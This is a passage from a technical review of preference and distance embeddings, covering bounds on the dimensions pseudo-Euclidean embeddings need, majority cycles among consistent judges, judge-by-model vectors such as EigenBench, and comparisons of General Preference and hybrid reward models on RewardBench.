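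The only remedy is a smaller ε. The guarantee from Muravya and colleagues requires a number of dimensions proportional to C² × ln(n)/ε², so a C of 11.5 multiplies the dimension by about 132. They also prove that the C² factor is unavoidable. For some tables that contain only the distances 1 and 2, the smallest possible C is about √n, and any error below 3/5 requires a number of dimensions proportional to n.

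Deng and colleagues' second method projects the centres of the balls. In the example, its error is ε times the enlarged squared distance, or 0.8 for A and B when ε = 0.1. This is less than 1.15 but still large compared with the true value of 1.

On ten data sets of synthetic, genomic, image and graph data, both methods usually beat an ordinary random projection. But even the best of the three methods had an average relative error above 1 on every data set, which is worse than putting all the items on a single point. Its errors ranged from 1.002 to 13.5. The pseudo-Euclidean method was more useful for clustering, where it beat ordinary projection on all four data sets tested. On one of them, from brain tumours, it cut the clustering cost from 728 to 3.13, although the best possible cost was 0.004.

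### Thresholds for the worst case

A poor result from one method leaves open whether a better one exists. Muravya and colleagues answer this for the worst case with bounds that hold for every method. They allow any mixture of positive and negative coordinates, and ask how many are needed to reproduce every squared distance with a relative error of at most ε. Their main results cover tables that obey the triangle inequality and have distances between 1 and 5. They also give bounds for tables that need not obey it:

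| Relative error in squared distances | Equivalent distortion | Dimension if the triangle inequality holds | Dimension if it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 4/5 | Below 3 | Proportional to n | Proportional to n |
| Between 4/5 and 12/13 | 3 to 5 | About √n, up to a factor of log n | Proportional to n |
| Above 12/13 | Above 5 | About log n | About log n |

The errors in this table are very large. At an error of 4/5, a squared distance of 1 may come out anywhere between 0.2 and 1.8. For smaller errors, the dimension has to grow in proportion to the number of items, so for the hardest tables no accurate embedding is much smaller than an exact one.

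The threshold of 4/5 comes from the triangle inequality. If the items are split into two groups and items in the same group are 2 apart, each pair across the groups can be either 1 or 3 apart, in any pattern. Distances greater than 3 are impossible in general, since an item may be 2 from another member of its group, which may be 1 from the item on the other side. The squared distances across the groups are 1 and 9. An error of 4/5 allows a value of 1.8 for both, so the embedding need not distinguish near pairs from far ones. Below 4/5, the ranges of acceptable values do not overlap, and the embedding must reproduce the whole pattern. Warren's theorem, which limited the patterns of winners in a tournament, then shows that most patterns need a dimension proportional to n.

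Without the triangle inequality, the distances can be 1 or 5 in any pattern. The ranges allowed for the two distances don't overlap until the error reaches 12/13, and the intermediate case with about √n dimensions disappears. For 427 items, some tables of this kind need at least 27 dimensions at any error below 12/13. If the two distances are 1 and M, the threshold is (M² − 1)/(M² + 1), so it approaches 1 as the violations grow.

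When the permitted error is above 12/13, the dimension is small because the embedding no longer has to distinguish any of the distances. A squared distance of about 1.92 is within that error of every value from 1 to 25, so all the items can be about equally far apart, which is possible in a number of dimensions proportional to log n. Such an embedding meets the standard but contains no information about the table.

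Better bounds are possible for tables with a helpful structure. Muravya and colleagues prove an upper bound on the number of dimensions for errors above 4/5. It depends on how much the distances vary among each item's nearest neighbours, so it works well for items that fall into compact clusters. But its constants are so large that it improves on n − 1 dimensions only for very large collections.

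### Why zero squared distances allow no reduction

In ordinary space, two items at distance zero share a point, which makes the table of distances easier to embed. In pseudo-Euclidean space, different points can have a squared distance of zero, and then allowing relative error may not reduce the number of dimensions needed at all. Even a 99% error on zero is still zero, so the embedding must reproduce every zero exactly.

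Muravya and colleagues give an example in which this forces the highest possible dimension. Take an even number n of items and divide them into pairs. Partners have a squared distance of 1, and all other squared distances are 0. Suppose that an embedding with a relative error below 1 used fewer than n − 1 dimensions:

1. With so few dimensions, we could give each item a weight, not all of them zero, so that the weights add up to zero and the weighted sum of the points is zero too.
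2. For such weights, the weighted sum of the squared distances from an item to all the others is the same number, S, whichever item we start from.
3. Each item has only one nonzero squared distance, the one to its partner, and that distance is still positive in the embedding. The partner's weight is therefore S divided by a positive number.
4. All the weights then have the same sign as S, or are all zero if S is zero. They cannot add up to zero unless they are all zero, which contradicts step 1.

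An odd number of items works the same way, with one extra item at squared distance zero from all the others. A table of 427 items can therefore need 426 dimensions, even if a relative error of 99% is allowed.

The obstacle disappears if we allow a fixed error instead of a relative one. In the example by Muravya and colleagues, the positive and negative parts of the squared distance add up to 1 for every pair, so projecting the two parts separately changes each squared distance by at most ε. With ε = 0.1, squared distances of 0 end up between −0.1 and 0.1, and those of 1 end up between 0.9 and 1.1. This takes a number of dimensions proportional to log n. For a million items, the Johnson–Lindenstrauss formula gives 11,842 positive and 11,842 negative coordinates, compared with 999,999 under the relative standard.

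## Can a cycle arise from judges or tasks that are each consistent?

In an embedding made of planes, a cycle comes from the way two items interact. A cycle can also come from pooling the votes of judges who each have a consistent ranking, as with the three readers who rank A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. A different embedding represents this case by giving each item a vector v and each judge a vector u. A judge's score for an item is the inner product u · v, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. Each judge prefers the item with the higher score and so has a consistent ranking, which means a cycle can appear only in the pooled vote.

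The judge can also be a task, such as coding. The item's vector is then a capability profile, with a coordinate for each skill, such as reasoning or writing, and the task's vector gives each skill's weight in that task.

### Three judges in a plane

Place A, B and C on a circle of radius one at 10°, 250° and 130°, and three judges on the same circle at 0°, 120° and 240°. The inner product of two vectors of length one is the cosine of the angle between them, so the scores are:

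| Judge | A (10°) | B (250°) | C (130°) | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.98 | −0.34 | −0.64 | A, B, C |
| 120° | −0.34 | −0.64 | 0.98 | C, A, B |
| 240° | −0.64 | 0.98 | −0.34 | B, C, A |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0 | tie |

The judges have the same rankings as the three readers, so the majority preference is cyclic, and the winner of each pair gets two thirds of the votes. But the average scores tie because the three judge vectors sum to zero.

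The votes and the averages disagree because a vote doesn't record the size of a judge's preference. Two judges prefer A to B, by 1.33 and 0.30, and the third prefers B by 1.63, so the average margin is zero. The majorities come close to two thirds only if the judges almost always vote for the option they score higher. If they vote with Bradley–Terry probabilities based on these scores, A beats B only 51% of the time. Making the judge vectors ten times longer raises this to 65%.

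A majority cycle in a plane is possible only if the judges' arrows surround the origin. If the arrows all lie within half a turn, the judges can be ordered by angle. For any two items, a straight line through the origin separates the judges who prefer one from those who prefer the other, and it splits this order at most once. The side with more than half the judges includes the middle one, so the majority always follows the middle judge's ranking. A majority cycle is therefore impossible when responses differ in only two qualities and every judge values both, however the judges weight them. With three qualities, a cycle can occur. If the responses rank A, B, C on helpfulness, B, C, A on accuracy, and C, A, B on tone, three judges who each care about a different one of these qualities produce a cycle.

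### How strong can such a cycle be?

The limit that Regenwetter and colleagues applied to Tversky's gambles gives the answer. In any mixture of rankings, the three win rates around a loop add up to at most 200%. Since P(C over A) is 1 − P(A over C), this is the same as

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

This is the triangle condition. Relabelling the items turns it into P(A over C) ≤ P(A over B) + P(B over C), a triangle inequality for a "distance" that depends on direction.

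In a symmetric three-item cycle, each favourite wins with the same probability p. The condition becomes 3p − 1 ≤ 1, so p can be at most 2/3, and the three judges in the plane reach this limit. Longer cycles allow a higher p because each judge's ranking can agree with all but one of the cycle's comparisons. The limit is 75% for a cycle of four items and 90% for a cycle of ten.

A three-item cycle in which each item beats the next 90% of the time fails the test, since 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.1 = 1.7, which is above the limit of 1. A judge with a ranking agrees with at most two of the three majorities, while a judge who holds the cycle agrees with all three. The three win rates add up to 2.7, so at least 70% of the judges must hold the cycle. Weaker cycles are harder to diagnose. With 100 votes per pair, three 73% majorities exceed the limit by about 2.5 standard errors, but three 70% majorities by only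 1.3.

Hess, Daly and Batley (2018) report in *Revisiting consistency with random utility maximisation* that, for up to five items, a mixture of rankings can produce the win rates if and only if every triple satisfies the triangle condition. With six items, the condition is no longer sufficient. Suppose three challengers are each paired with one of three champions. Each challenger wins half its contests against its own champion and always loses to the other two champions, and all other contests are even. Every triple satisfies the condition. But if challengers 1 and 2 both beat their own champions in the same ranking, then challenger 1 is above champion 1, who is above challenger 2, who is above champion 2, who is above challenger 1, which is impossible. The same holds for any two challengers, so each ranking contains at most one of the three upsets. Their probabilities can therefore add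 up to at most 100%, but the win rates require 150%.

Nobody has a complete and manageable list of conditions for larger sets. For eight items, the list has at least 488,602,996 inequalities, according to *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows* (2017).

Random errors by the judges do not necessarily raise the 2/3 limit. A Bradley–Terry judge behaves as if it added random noise to each item's score and then picked the item with the higher total. Each draw of the noise produces a ranking, so the judge is equivalent to a mixture of rankings. *Primary Facets Of Order Polytopes* (2015) credits the general equivalence between noisy scores and mixtures of rankings to H. D. Block and Jacob Marschak in 1960. A pool of Bradley–Terry judges therefore has the same limit as a pool of judges who each follow a fixed ranking.

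The limit assumes that the same mixture of judges and tasks applies to every pair. Suppose users compare A with B on coding prompts, B with C on mathematics and C with A on writing. If the first model in each pair wins 90% of the time, the pooled table has a 90% cycle, even though each task may have a consistent ranking of the three models. This could realistically happen in public votes. Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun (2026) point out in *LLM Evaluation as Tensor Completion* that popular models receive many more comparisons than others and that users' interests determine the prompts. Only a design that gives every pair the same judges and tasks can show that a 90% cycle comes from cyclic judges.

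### Several rankings inside one AI model

The mixture of judges can also exist within a single language model. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) treats one model's repeated choices as coming from a pool of several rankings, and interprets intransitivity as a sign that the model has more than one ranking.

The triangle condition tests this idea. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2026) applied the condition to 20 language models. The study used five sets of five gambles, including three sets from Tversky's experiments, and six ways of wording the choice, for 30 cases per model. A case passed only if all ten triples of gambles met the condition. Song and colleagues read the choice probabilities directly from the models and averaged them over both orders of presentation.

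Temperature controls how random a model's output is. On average, the models passed in 25.2 of the 30 cases at the lowest temperature and in 28.1 at the highest. Song and colleagues note that higher temperatures push every probability towards 50%, and a model that chooses between two options at random always passes. Gemma 3 27B passed in only about five or six cases at any temperature.

Passing the triangle condition is also weak evidence that the majority choices form a ranking. A cycle with 60% win rates passes. Win rates of 90% for A over B, 90% for B over C and 60% for A over C fail, although they follow the ranking A, B, C. Instruction-tuned models met the triangle condition in fewer cases than untuned ones (24.9 against 28.5), but their majority choices formed a ranking in more (24.4 against 19.9).

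Showing a model its ten latest choices lowered the average pass count across 12 models from 26.4 to 16.7. A fixed mixture of rankings would not change this way, so part of the inconsistency depends on context.

### Voters and proposals in space

Political theorists studied the same construction decades before AI developers did. McGarvey (1953), in *A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes*, proved that majority voting among consistent individuals can produce any pattern of winners whatsoever. One way to build the voters is to add two for each pair in which X should beat Y:

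1. One voter ranks X first, Y second and the rest in some order.
2. The other voter ranks the rest in the reverse order, followed by X and then Y.

McGarvey's proof uses two voters for each pair of items. Both prefer X to Y, and their votes cancel out on every other pair. *What Majority Decisions Are Possible* gives the total as m(m − 1) voters for m items, which Richard Stearns later cut to about one voter per item. In McGarvey's construction, every contest is decided by two votes. With three items the result is 4 to 2, which is the 2/3 limit, but with the 427 models on the text leaderboard the margin would be two votes out of 181,902. Consistent judges can therefore produce any set of pairwise winners, but not any set of winning margins.

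In spatial voting, each voter has an ideal point and votes for the nearer of two proposals. If all the items are equally far from the origin, the item nearest a judge's ideal point also has the highest inner product with it, so the three judges in the plane are spatial voters. If the voters and proposals lie on a line, the proposal closest to the middle voter beats every other, so it cannot be part of a cycle.

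McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, showed how badly this breaks down with more dimensions. Unless some proposal is unbeatable, every proposal belongs to one enormous cycle. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, proved under more general conditions that a chain of majority votes can connect almost any two points. Put the three voters at the judges' positions, one unit from the centre, and start with a proposal at the centre:

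| Vote | Current proposal | New proposal | Voters in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | (−0.95, 0) | 120° and 240° |
| 2 | (−0.95, 0) | (0, −1.65) | 0° and 240° |
| 3 | (0, −1.65) | (1.90, 1.65) | 0° and 120° |

Each new proposal wins two votes to one, but the last one is 1.9, 2.5 and 3.5 units from the three voters. All three would rather return to the centre, and a vote to do so closes the cycle.

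Someone who chooses the order of the votes could in theory steer a group to almost any outcome. But Feld, Grofman and Miller found in *Limits on Agenda Control* that it is generally much easier to move outcomes towards the centre than away from it, so plausible sequences of votes probably end in the central area.

### EigenBench: a vector for each judge and each model

*EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) applies the judge-by-item idea to values. It starts with a group of language models, a list of criteria for a trait such as kindness, and a set of prompts. Two models answer a prompt, and a third judges which answer fits the criteria better. The judge first writes a reflection on each answer, then compares the answers in both orders. Contradictory verdicts count as a tie.

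The fitted strength of model j in the eyes of judge i is exp(uᵢ · vⱼ), where uᵢ is the "judge lens" and vⱼ the "model disposition". The chance that the judge prefers j to k is

exp(uᵢ · vⱼ) / [exp(uᵢ · vⱼ) + exp(uᵢ · vₖ) + λᵢ exp(uᵢ · (vⱼ + vₖ)/2)],

where λᵢ measures how readily the judge declares a tie. Without the tie term, each judge follows its own Bradley–Terry model. A further step combines the judges into one score per model, with more weight on judges that score well themselves.

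In one experiment, Chang and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku judge kindness as 20 historical personas, then embedded the personas in two dimensions. One language model played every persona, yet the judge vectors ranged from secular figures such as Richard Feynman to religious ones such as Pope Francis, so a record of the judge should include its instructions. All the judge vectors lay within 90 degrees of each other. By the middle-judge argument, these personas could not produce a majority cycle if each always voted for the model it scored higher. The axes have no fixed scale or direction, but stretching or rotating them would not change this result because it cannot spread the vectors beyond 180 degrees.

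Human judges were more varied. Seven people made about 400 judgments each, and when Chang and colleagues fitted them together with eight language models, the average human vector was close to the origin. Cycles are possible in a pool like this because its members' preferences largely cancel out.

Chang and colleagues also measured how far apart judges' scores for the models were. The average distance was 0.3133 between two humans and 0.3130 between a human and a language-model judge, which they take to mean that language-model judges approximate people as well as people approximate one another. But the human average includes each person's distance of zero from themselves. Without those zeros it is 0.366, so the people differed more from one another than from the language-model judges. Small samples probably explain part of that gap.

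To choose the number of dimensions, d, Chang and colleagues try several values and keep the one that best predicts comparisons left out of the fit. With d = 1, all judges share one scale. With d = N, where N is the number of judges, each judge's ranking can be unrelated to the others. The best value was often N, though two dimensions did nearly as well for small groups. With 37 models and 140,000 comparisons, the prediction error kept falling until about 30 dimensions. A table of 37 judges and 37 models needs at most 36, so the embedding compresses very little for a large and varied group.

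As a check against known answers, 15 models judged one another's choices on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, without seeing the correct answers. The resulting ranking agreed fairly well with the models' real scores (Kendall's τ = 0.77). This supports the pooled consensus more than the separate judge vectors, because the check used a single ranking.

### Ranking models by task

A leaderboard can treat each kind of prompt as a judge. *Low Rank for Rank* (Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun, 2026) puts the models' abilities in a table with a row for each task and a column for each model. Each row holds the scores of a separate Bradley–Terry model.

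The method assumes that the table of scores has a low rank, meaning that a few shared factors, such as reasoning, instruction following or style, explain all the tasks. Votes on one task therefore help rank models on another. The method also needs every task and every pair of models to receive a fair share of votes, and no factor may rest on just a few tasks or models. Votes reveal only differences between models on the same task, so each task's scores must add up to zero. The table can show that a model is relatively better at coding than at writing, but not that coding is harder.

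Li and colleagues tested this on 81,150 votes from Arena, covering 30 models and ten tasks. They chose rank 3 because three factors accounted for more than 94% of the squared total in the table fitted to all the votes. A rank-3 table has 108 free numbers, against 290 for ten separate Bradley–Terry models. They then discarded part of the data and measured how much of each task's top five came out wrong, averaged over the tasks:

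| Share of votes used | Rank-3 table | Separate model per task |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 58% | 65% |
| 10% | 36% | 43% |
| 20% | 29% | 33% |
| 50% | 22% | 20% |

Sharing information helps only when votes are scarce. The comparison favours the separate method as its data approach the full set, because the "correct" top five came from separate models fitted to all the votes. It also favours the low-rank method when data are scarce, because the choice of rank 3 relied on the full set. Even with half the votes, both methods got about one in five of the top models wrong.

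The gain in certainty followed the same pattern. With 20% of the votes, the low-rank method certified in 22% of trials that Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the ten best models at mathematics, while the separate models never did. With all the votes, both methods always did, and the separate models gave slightly narrower ranges for Gemini's rank.

The other paper by the same three researchers extends the table to more conditions, such as languages, user groups and time periods. Each new condition multiplies the number of cells and leaves fewer votes in each, so the estimates depend more on the assumption of a few shared factors.

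### When nobody records the judge

Most preference data do not record who made each judgment, so many different populations fit the same pooled table. The 2/3 cycle could come from three groups of readers with fixed rankings, from one reader who switches between those rankings, or from readers who all hold the cycle but err a third of the time. If each reader judges only one pair, no number of votes can distinguish fixed rankings from a shared cycle, but asking each reader about all three pairs could. Readers with fixed rankings would never give cyclic answers, while readers who hold the cycle and err a third of the time would do so in 8/27 + 1/27, or a third, of cases.

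*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual practice as treating annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise. With enough data and a separately fitted score for each response, a Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to pooled votes ranks responses by their average win rate against the others. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proved the same result for preferences that depend on unrecorded context. The three responses in the example therefore get the same reward, although every judge has a clear favourite.

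*Distributional Preference Learning* proposes a model that predicts a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single score, but this does not necessarily help. In the table of three judges, A, B and C have the same three scores in a different order, so their distributions are identical and independent draws from them give 50% for every pair. The distributions don't record which scores belong to the same judge. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) makes the general objection that averaging over hidden context discards the fact that one annotator's tastes persist across comparisons.

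Response times can reveal margins that votes discard. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses a model of decision-making in which the time a person takes depends on the strength of the preference. The method estimates the population's average preference without knowing who voted. In the example, a perfect estimate would be zero in every direction, which correctly describes the average judge but none of the three actual judges.

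### Judge vectors or cyclic planes?

A 60% cycle fits both kinds of embedding, so the pooled votes cannot decide between them. They differ in what else they can express:

| | Cyclic planes shared by all judges | A vector for each judge and item |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest symmetric cycle of three | Anything below 100% | 2/3 |
| Cycles within one judge's choices | Yes | No |
| Different favourites for different judges | No | Yes |
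| Needed for each vote | The two items and the winner | The judge or task as well |

Neither explanation covers everything. Chang and colleagues tested five language models and found that 3–6% of each judge's triples were cyclic even after the judges wrote reflections. Judge vectors cannot represent these cycles. A plane that reproduces the 2/3 cycle perfectly still gives the wrong winner for one judge in three on every pair. Its probabilities are accurate for a randomly chosen judge, but they do not identify the minority or show whether it is the same people each time. Whichever of A, B and C a developer picks for everyone, one judge ranks it first, another second and the third last. With judge vectors, the developer could give each judge the response that judge likes best.

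Estimating a judge's vector takes many votes from that judge. AI judges can make thousands of comparisons, and a task's vector can draw on votes from many users, but estimating one for a visitor who votes once on a public site is much harder. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) notes that in Arena's Bradley–Terry model, the chance of winning does not depend on the user. Splitting the votes by task only partly solves this problem, because two people who want opposite things from a story still share one ranking for creative writing.

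Low-rank reward modelling reduces the number of votes needed from each person. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes learning a small set of reward functions from a large group of annotators and giving each annotator a weight for every function. Adding a person then requires only a few new weights. The risk is that the shared functions reflect the original group's tastes. If a small minority cares about a quality that hardly affects the overall error, choosing the number of dimensions by that error may leave the quality out. No choice of weights can then describe those people's preferences.

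## Do embedding models predict choices better than a single score?

Cyclic planes, unlike judge vectors, do not require a record of who made each judgment. The best-known model that places AI responses in such planes is the General Preference Model, built by Zhang and colleagues. It reproduces constructed cycles that no single score can fit. On ordinary benchmarks, its lead over a single score is much smaller, differs between studies, and may not come from modeling cycles.

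### How the General Preference Model scores a response

The General Preference Model is a language model with two small added layers. It compares two responses to a prompt as follows:

1. The language model reads the prompt and one response. The first added layer, the embedding head, turns the model's internal state at the end of the text into an even number of coordinates, two for each plane.
2. The model rescales the coordinates so that the response's whole vector has length one.
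3. The second added layer, the scale gate, reads only the prompt and gives each plane k a scale λₖ, which is never negative.
4. After the same steps for the other response, the score of i over j is the sum of the cross products, each multiplied by its plane's scale:

s(i, j) = Σₖ λₖ [uₖ(i)vₖ(j) − vₖ(i)uₖ(j)].

5. The probability that i beats j is 1 / (1 + exp(−s(i, j)/β)), where β is a constant that Zhang and colleagues set to 0.1.

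Training uses ordinary preference pairs. The loss for each pair is −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the response people preferred. This loss is 0.11 if P is 90%, 0.69 if P is 50% and 2.30 if P is 10%. The model needs to process each response only once, and it cannot be biased towards the first response, because swapping the two flips the sign of the score.

*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the formula to older work in utility theory, which replaced the utility of one option with a skew-symmetric function of two options. Unlike that work, it uses a language model to compute the coordinates from text, so the formula also applies to responses that nobody has compared.

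Because the embeddings have a fixed length, every response in a single plane lies on a circle and differs from the others only in its angle. This leaves only one free number per response, as in the Bradley–Terry model. The largest possible log-odds score for a prompt is λ/β. If λ is 0.25, three responses a third of a turn apart form a cycle in which each beats the next about 90% of the time.

Such a plane cannot reproduce a Bradley–Terry model exactly, because Bradley–Terry responses lie on a straight line rather than on a circle. A short arc of the circle comes close if the scale is large. Two planes can match the model exactly. The responses lie along the line in the first plane and on a single ray from the origin in the second, at whatever distance gives each full vector length one. Responses on the same ray tie, so the second plane doesn't change any score.

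In a one-plane model, the scale gate cannot change any winner, because it multiplies every score for a prompt by the same number. With several planes it can change the winner, for example when one plane favours A and another favours B. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the planes capture qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and style. They did not test this, and the benchmark results do not depend on it.

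### The four constructed cycles

Zhang and colleagues took their cycles from UltraFeedback, a public data set with ratings of each response for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They looked for three responses to one prompt in which A had the higher rating than B on one criterion, B than C on another, and C than A on a third. They then labelled A, B and C the winners of these three pairs. Four combinations of criteria gave four data sets with 216 to 363 instances each. They trained both kinds of model from Gemma-2B-it, a language model with two billion parameters:

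| Criteria in the cycle | Single score | General Preference Model |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty, truthfulness, helpfulness | 62.4% | 100% |
| Instruction following, truthfulness, helpfulness | 61.6% | 100% |
| Instruction following, honesty, helpfulness | 50.0% | 100% |
| Instruction following, honesty, truthfulness | 62.9% | 100% |

A single score can correctly predict at most two thirds of the pairs in a cycle of three. Three of the six possible orders of A, B and C agree with two of the winners, and the other three agree with only one, so arbitrary scores get half the pairs right on average. The single score came close to the 66.7% ceiling on three of the four data sets, so Zhang and colleagues' statement that it performs like random guessing is accurate only for the third data set.

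The 100% accuracy is evidence of what the model can fit, but weak evidence of how well it predicts new cases. Zhang and colleagues measured it on the training data set, after 50 passes through a few hundred instances, although they say that the test used different pairs of responses. The geometry alone would not let a model infer the missing preference in a cycle. Training a one-plane model on "A over B" and "B over C" pushes the angle between each pair towards 90°, where the sine is largest. A and C then end up opposite each other, so the model predicts a tie between them.

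The cycles also exist only because the criterion changes from pair to pair and the model's input doesn't include it. A model that had one score per criterion and received the criterion as input would fit every pair. As in the earlier example of users who compare each pair on a different task, the cycles can arise even if no judge has a cyclic preference.

Zhang and colleagues offer two other UltraFeedback prompts as evidence that cycles can occur when the criteria stay the same. In the first, three responses describe an arts centre in Mississippi:

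| Response | Instruction following | Honesty | Truthfulness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 |

They argue that A beats B because A is more accurate, that some evaluators would prefer B to C because B discusses the right institution, and that others would prefer C to A because C is more thorough. This is a conjecture about several evaluators, and they have no votes to support it. The ratings point to a different result, since C is ahead of B on three of the four criteria and ahead of A on two of the three where they differ, while A and B each win two criteria against each other. In the second example, their cycle requires A to beat B, but B is rated higher on three of the four criteria.

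### Gains on RewardBench

RewardBench tests whether a model can tell a better response from a worse one in ordinary chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. Zhang and colleagues trained both kinds of model on about 80,000 preference pairs, starting from Gemma-2B-it and from the larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table gives the percentage of correct choices for the single score and for the embedding size with the best average:

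| Test | 2B, single score | 2B, six coordinates | 8B, single score | 8B, eight coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 67.32 | 79.61 | 88.55 | 93.58 |
| Harder chat | 63.37 | 75.66 | 85.75 | 87.50 |
| Safety | 85.68 | 85.27 | 91.49 | 91.08 |
| Reasoning | 83.04 | 88.61 | 96.47 | 95.44 |
| Average | 74.85 | 82.29 | 90.56 | 91.90 |

Embeddings beat the single score by 7.44 points on average with the 2B model and by 1.34 with the 8B model, where they did worse on safety and reasoning. These gains are the best among four embedding sizes, which Zhang and colleagues compared on the benchmark itself. Averaged over all four sizes, the gains are 6.2 and 1.1 points.

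For the 8B model, small design choices mattered about as much as the embedding did. Zhang and colleagues tested 16 versions, trying each embedding size with and without the scale gate and the unit length. The 8B averages ranged from 90.18 to 91.90, and three versions fell below the single score. For the 2B model, all 16 versions beat the single score, with averages between 80.18 and 82.29.

The 2B gain shrank when Huang and colleagues trained the models again:

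| | Single score | Best embedding | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, Zhang and colleagues | 74.85 | 82.29 | 7.44 |
| 2B, Huang and colleagues | 79.76 | 80.99 | 1.23 |
| 8B, Zhang and colleagues | 90.56 | 91.90 | 1.34 |
| 8B, Huang and colleagues | 90.46 | 91.14 | 0.68 |

Most of the change in the 2B gain comes from the better single-score model in Huang and colleagues' experiments. They divided every model's score by 0.1 before computing probabilities. Zhang and colleagues list that constant only for the embedding model, so their single-score model may have had worse training settings. The cause is uncertain because the two teams may also have used different versions of the training data, and Huang and colleagues tried only two embedding sizes.

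Even a reliable gain on RewardBench would not be evidence of cyclic preferences. Each test has one better and one worse response, so a good enough single score could pass them all. The one-plane 2B model gained 5.5 points with just one free number per response, possibly because the embedding is easier to train. Testing whether cycles matter would require several responses to the same prompt, human judgments of every pair, and a count of how many cyclic triples each model predicts correctly.

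### Adding a score to the embedding

Huang and colleagues argue that the General Preference Model mixes up overall quality and cyclic differences. Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model separates them by adding a single score to the embedding:

s(i, j) = r(i) − r(j) + (cross products of the embeddings).

A third added layer computes r, which the model clips to a fixed range. The rest of the model is unchanged, with unit-length vectors and scales that depend on the prompt. The full model becomes a Bradley–Terry model if the cross products are set to zero and a General Preference Model if r is set to zero.

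Huang and colleagues call their smallest version "2+1", for two embedding coordinates and one score. But the score takes up two coordinates of its own when written as a cross product, because each response then has the coordinates (r, 1), where r is its score. The "2+1" model therefore has four coordinates, one of them constant, and its table of log-odds can have rank 4. The natural comparison is with the four-coordinate embedding model, which can also reach rank 4, rather than the two-coordinate one. The hybrid has two free numbers per response, a score and an angle, while a four-coordinate vector of length one has three.

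### Can an embedding hold an answer that beats every other?

The case for the separate score rests on a theorem with two parts. The first part is about a cycle and an answer that beats every member of it. The four-item example showed that representing both takes two planes. Huang and colleagues prove that the same four-dimensional arrangement, with one plane for the cycle and one for the dominant answer's wins, works for a cycle of any length. It also works when every vector must have length one, because shrinking the members' arrows doesn't change any winner.

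The second part is the earlier result that, for any fixed number of planes, there is a cycle to which no dominant answer can be added. This appears to contradict the first part. The proof fixes the members on the same circle in every plane. The score of a candidate dominant answer against a member at angle θ is then a single sine wave in θ, whatever the candidate's arrows are. A sine wave is negative over half of the circle, so the candidate loses to some members once there are enough of them.

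This proves that nobody can add a dominant answer to that particular drawing, but not that the results need more planes. With d planes, the members' scores against one another are d × sin(angle between them). One plane with arrows √d times as long gives the same scores and leaves the other planes free for the dominant answer.

The second part is therefore false if a "cycle" means a simple loop like the one in the proof. It is true if an "arbitrary cycle" means any set of answers that lie on one loop, whatever the results of the other comparisons. Some of these sets are doubly regular tournaments, which need at least √n dimensions once a dominant answer is added. But the hybrid can't represent these tournaments either, because a fixed number of planes plus a score also has a fixed rank.

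The true difference between the two models is smaller. If a set of answers fits into d planes, adding a dominant answer never requires more than d + 1, since that answer can have its own plane. The hybrid uses its score to represent the dominant answer, and the score also takes up a plane. Any advantage of the hybrid over an embedding with one more plane must come from how easily training finds a good solution.

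Huang and colleagues' own experiment fits that explanation. They again used UltraFeedback ratings, this time with three responses in a cycle and a fourth that was better than all of them. Accuracy rose from 50% to a plateau at about 75%, then towards 100%. The plateau occurs because the three pairs with the dominant response are easy and guessing gets half of the other three right, which makes 4.5 out of 6. The hybrid reached the plateau sooner than the four-coordinate embedding and ended with higher accuracy, even though the four-coordinate embedding can represent the whole pattern. The two-coordinate embedding, which has only one plane, never learned the cycle.

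### The hybrid on RewardBench 2

RewardBench 2 is a harder successor to RewardBench. The model has to pick the correct answer from four, so guessing scores about 25%. One of its six domains, Ties, has questions with several valid answers. Huang and colleagues trained every model themselves on the same 80,000 pairs:

| Model | 2B average | 8B average |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | 55.93 | 70.10 |
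| Embedding, two coordinates | 55.32 | 70.08 |
| Embedding, four coordinates | 56.40 | 69.69 |
| Hybrid, 2+1 | 57.63 | 70.95 |
| Hybrid, 4+1 | 57.12 | 70.67 |

The embedding alone barely beats the single score in one of its four entries and loses in the other three. The hybrid beats both in every entry, but its largest lead over the strongest rival is 1.23 points for the 2B model and 0.85 for the 8B model. Judging by the percentages, there are about 1,865 questions in all, so each average has a standard error of about 1.2 points. The comparisons are somewhat more reliable than that because all the models answer the same questions, but the tables include no error bars or repeated training runs.

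The averages also give each domain equal weight, whatever its size. If every question counts equally, the 8B single score gets 1,422 right, the two-coordinate embedding 1,438 and the hybrid 1,454. Both alternatives look better by this count than by the averages. The hybrid was ahead of the single score on factual accuracy and staying focused, but behind it on mathematics (60.11 against 64.48).

Huang and colleagues cite the Ties domain as evidence that the hybrid handles subtle preferences well. For the 8B model, the hybrid scored 74.51 there and the single score 73.53, a difference of one question out of 102.

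They also removed parts of the hybrid one at a time. In the 2B version of "2+1", making the scale independent of the prompt lowered the average from 57.63 to 56.49, erasing nearly all of its lead over the four-coordinate embedding. Removing the limit on r lowered the average by 0.52 points, and removing the unit length lowered it by 0.79. But the larger hybrid, the 8B "4+1" version, did better without some of these parts. Without the unit length, its average rose from 70.67 to 71.25, the highest of any 8B model in the study. Three of the twelve removals raised the average and nine lowered it. The hybrid's lead is therefore about as large as the effect of these design choices.

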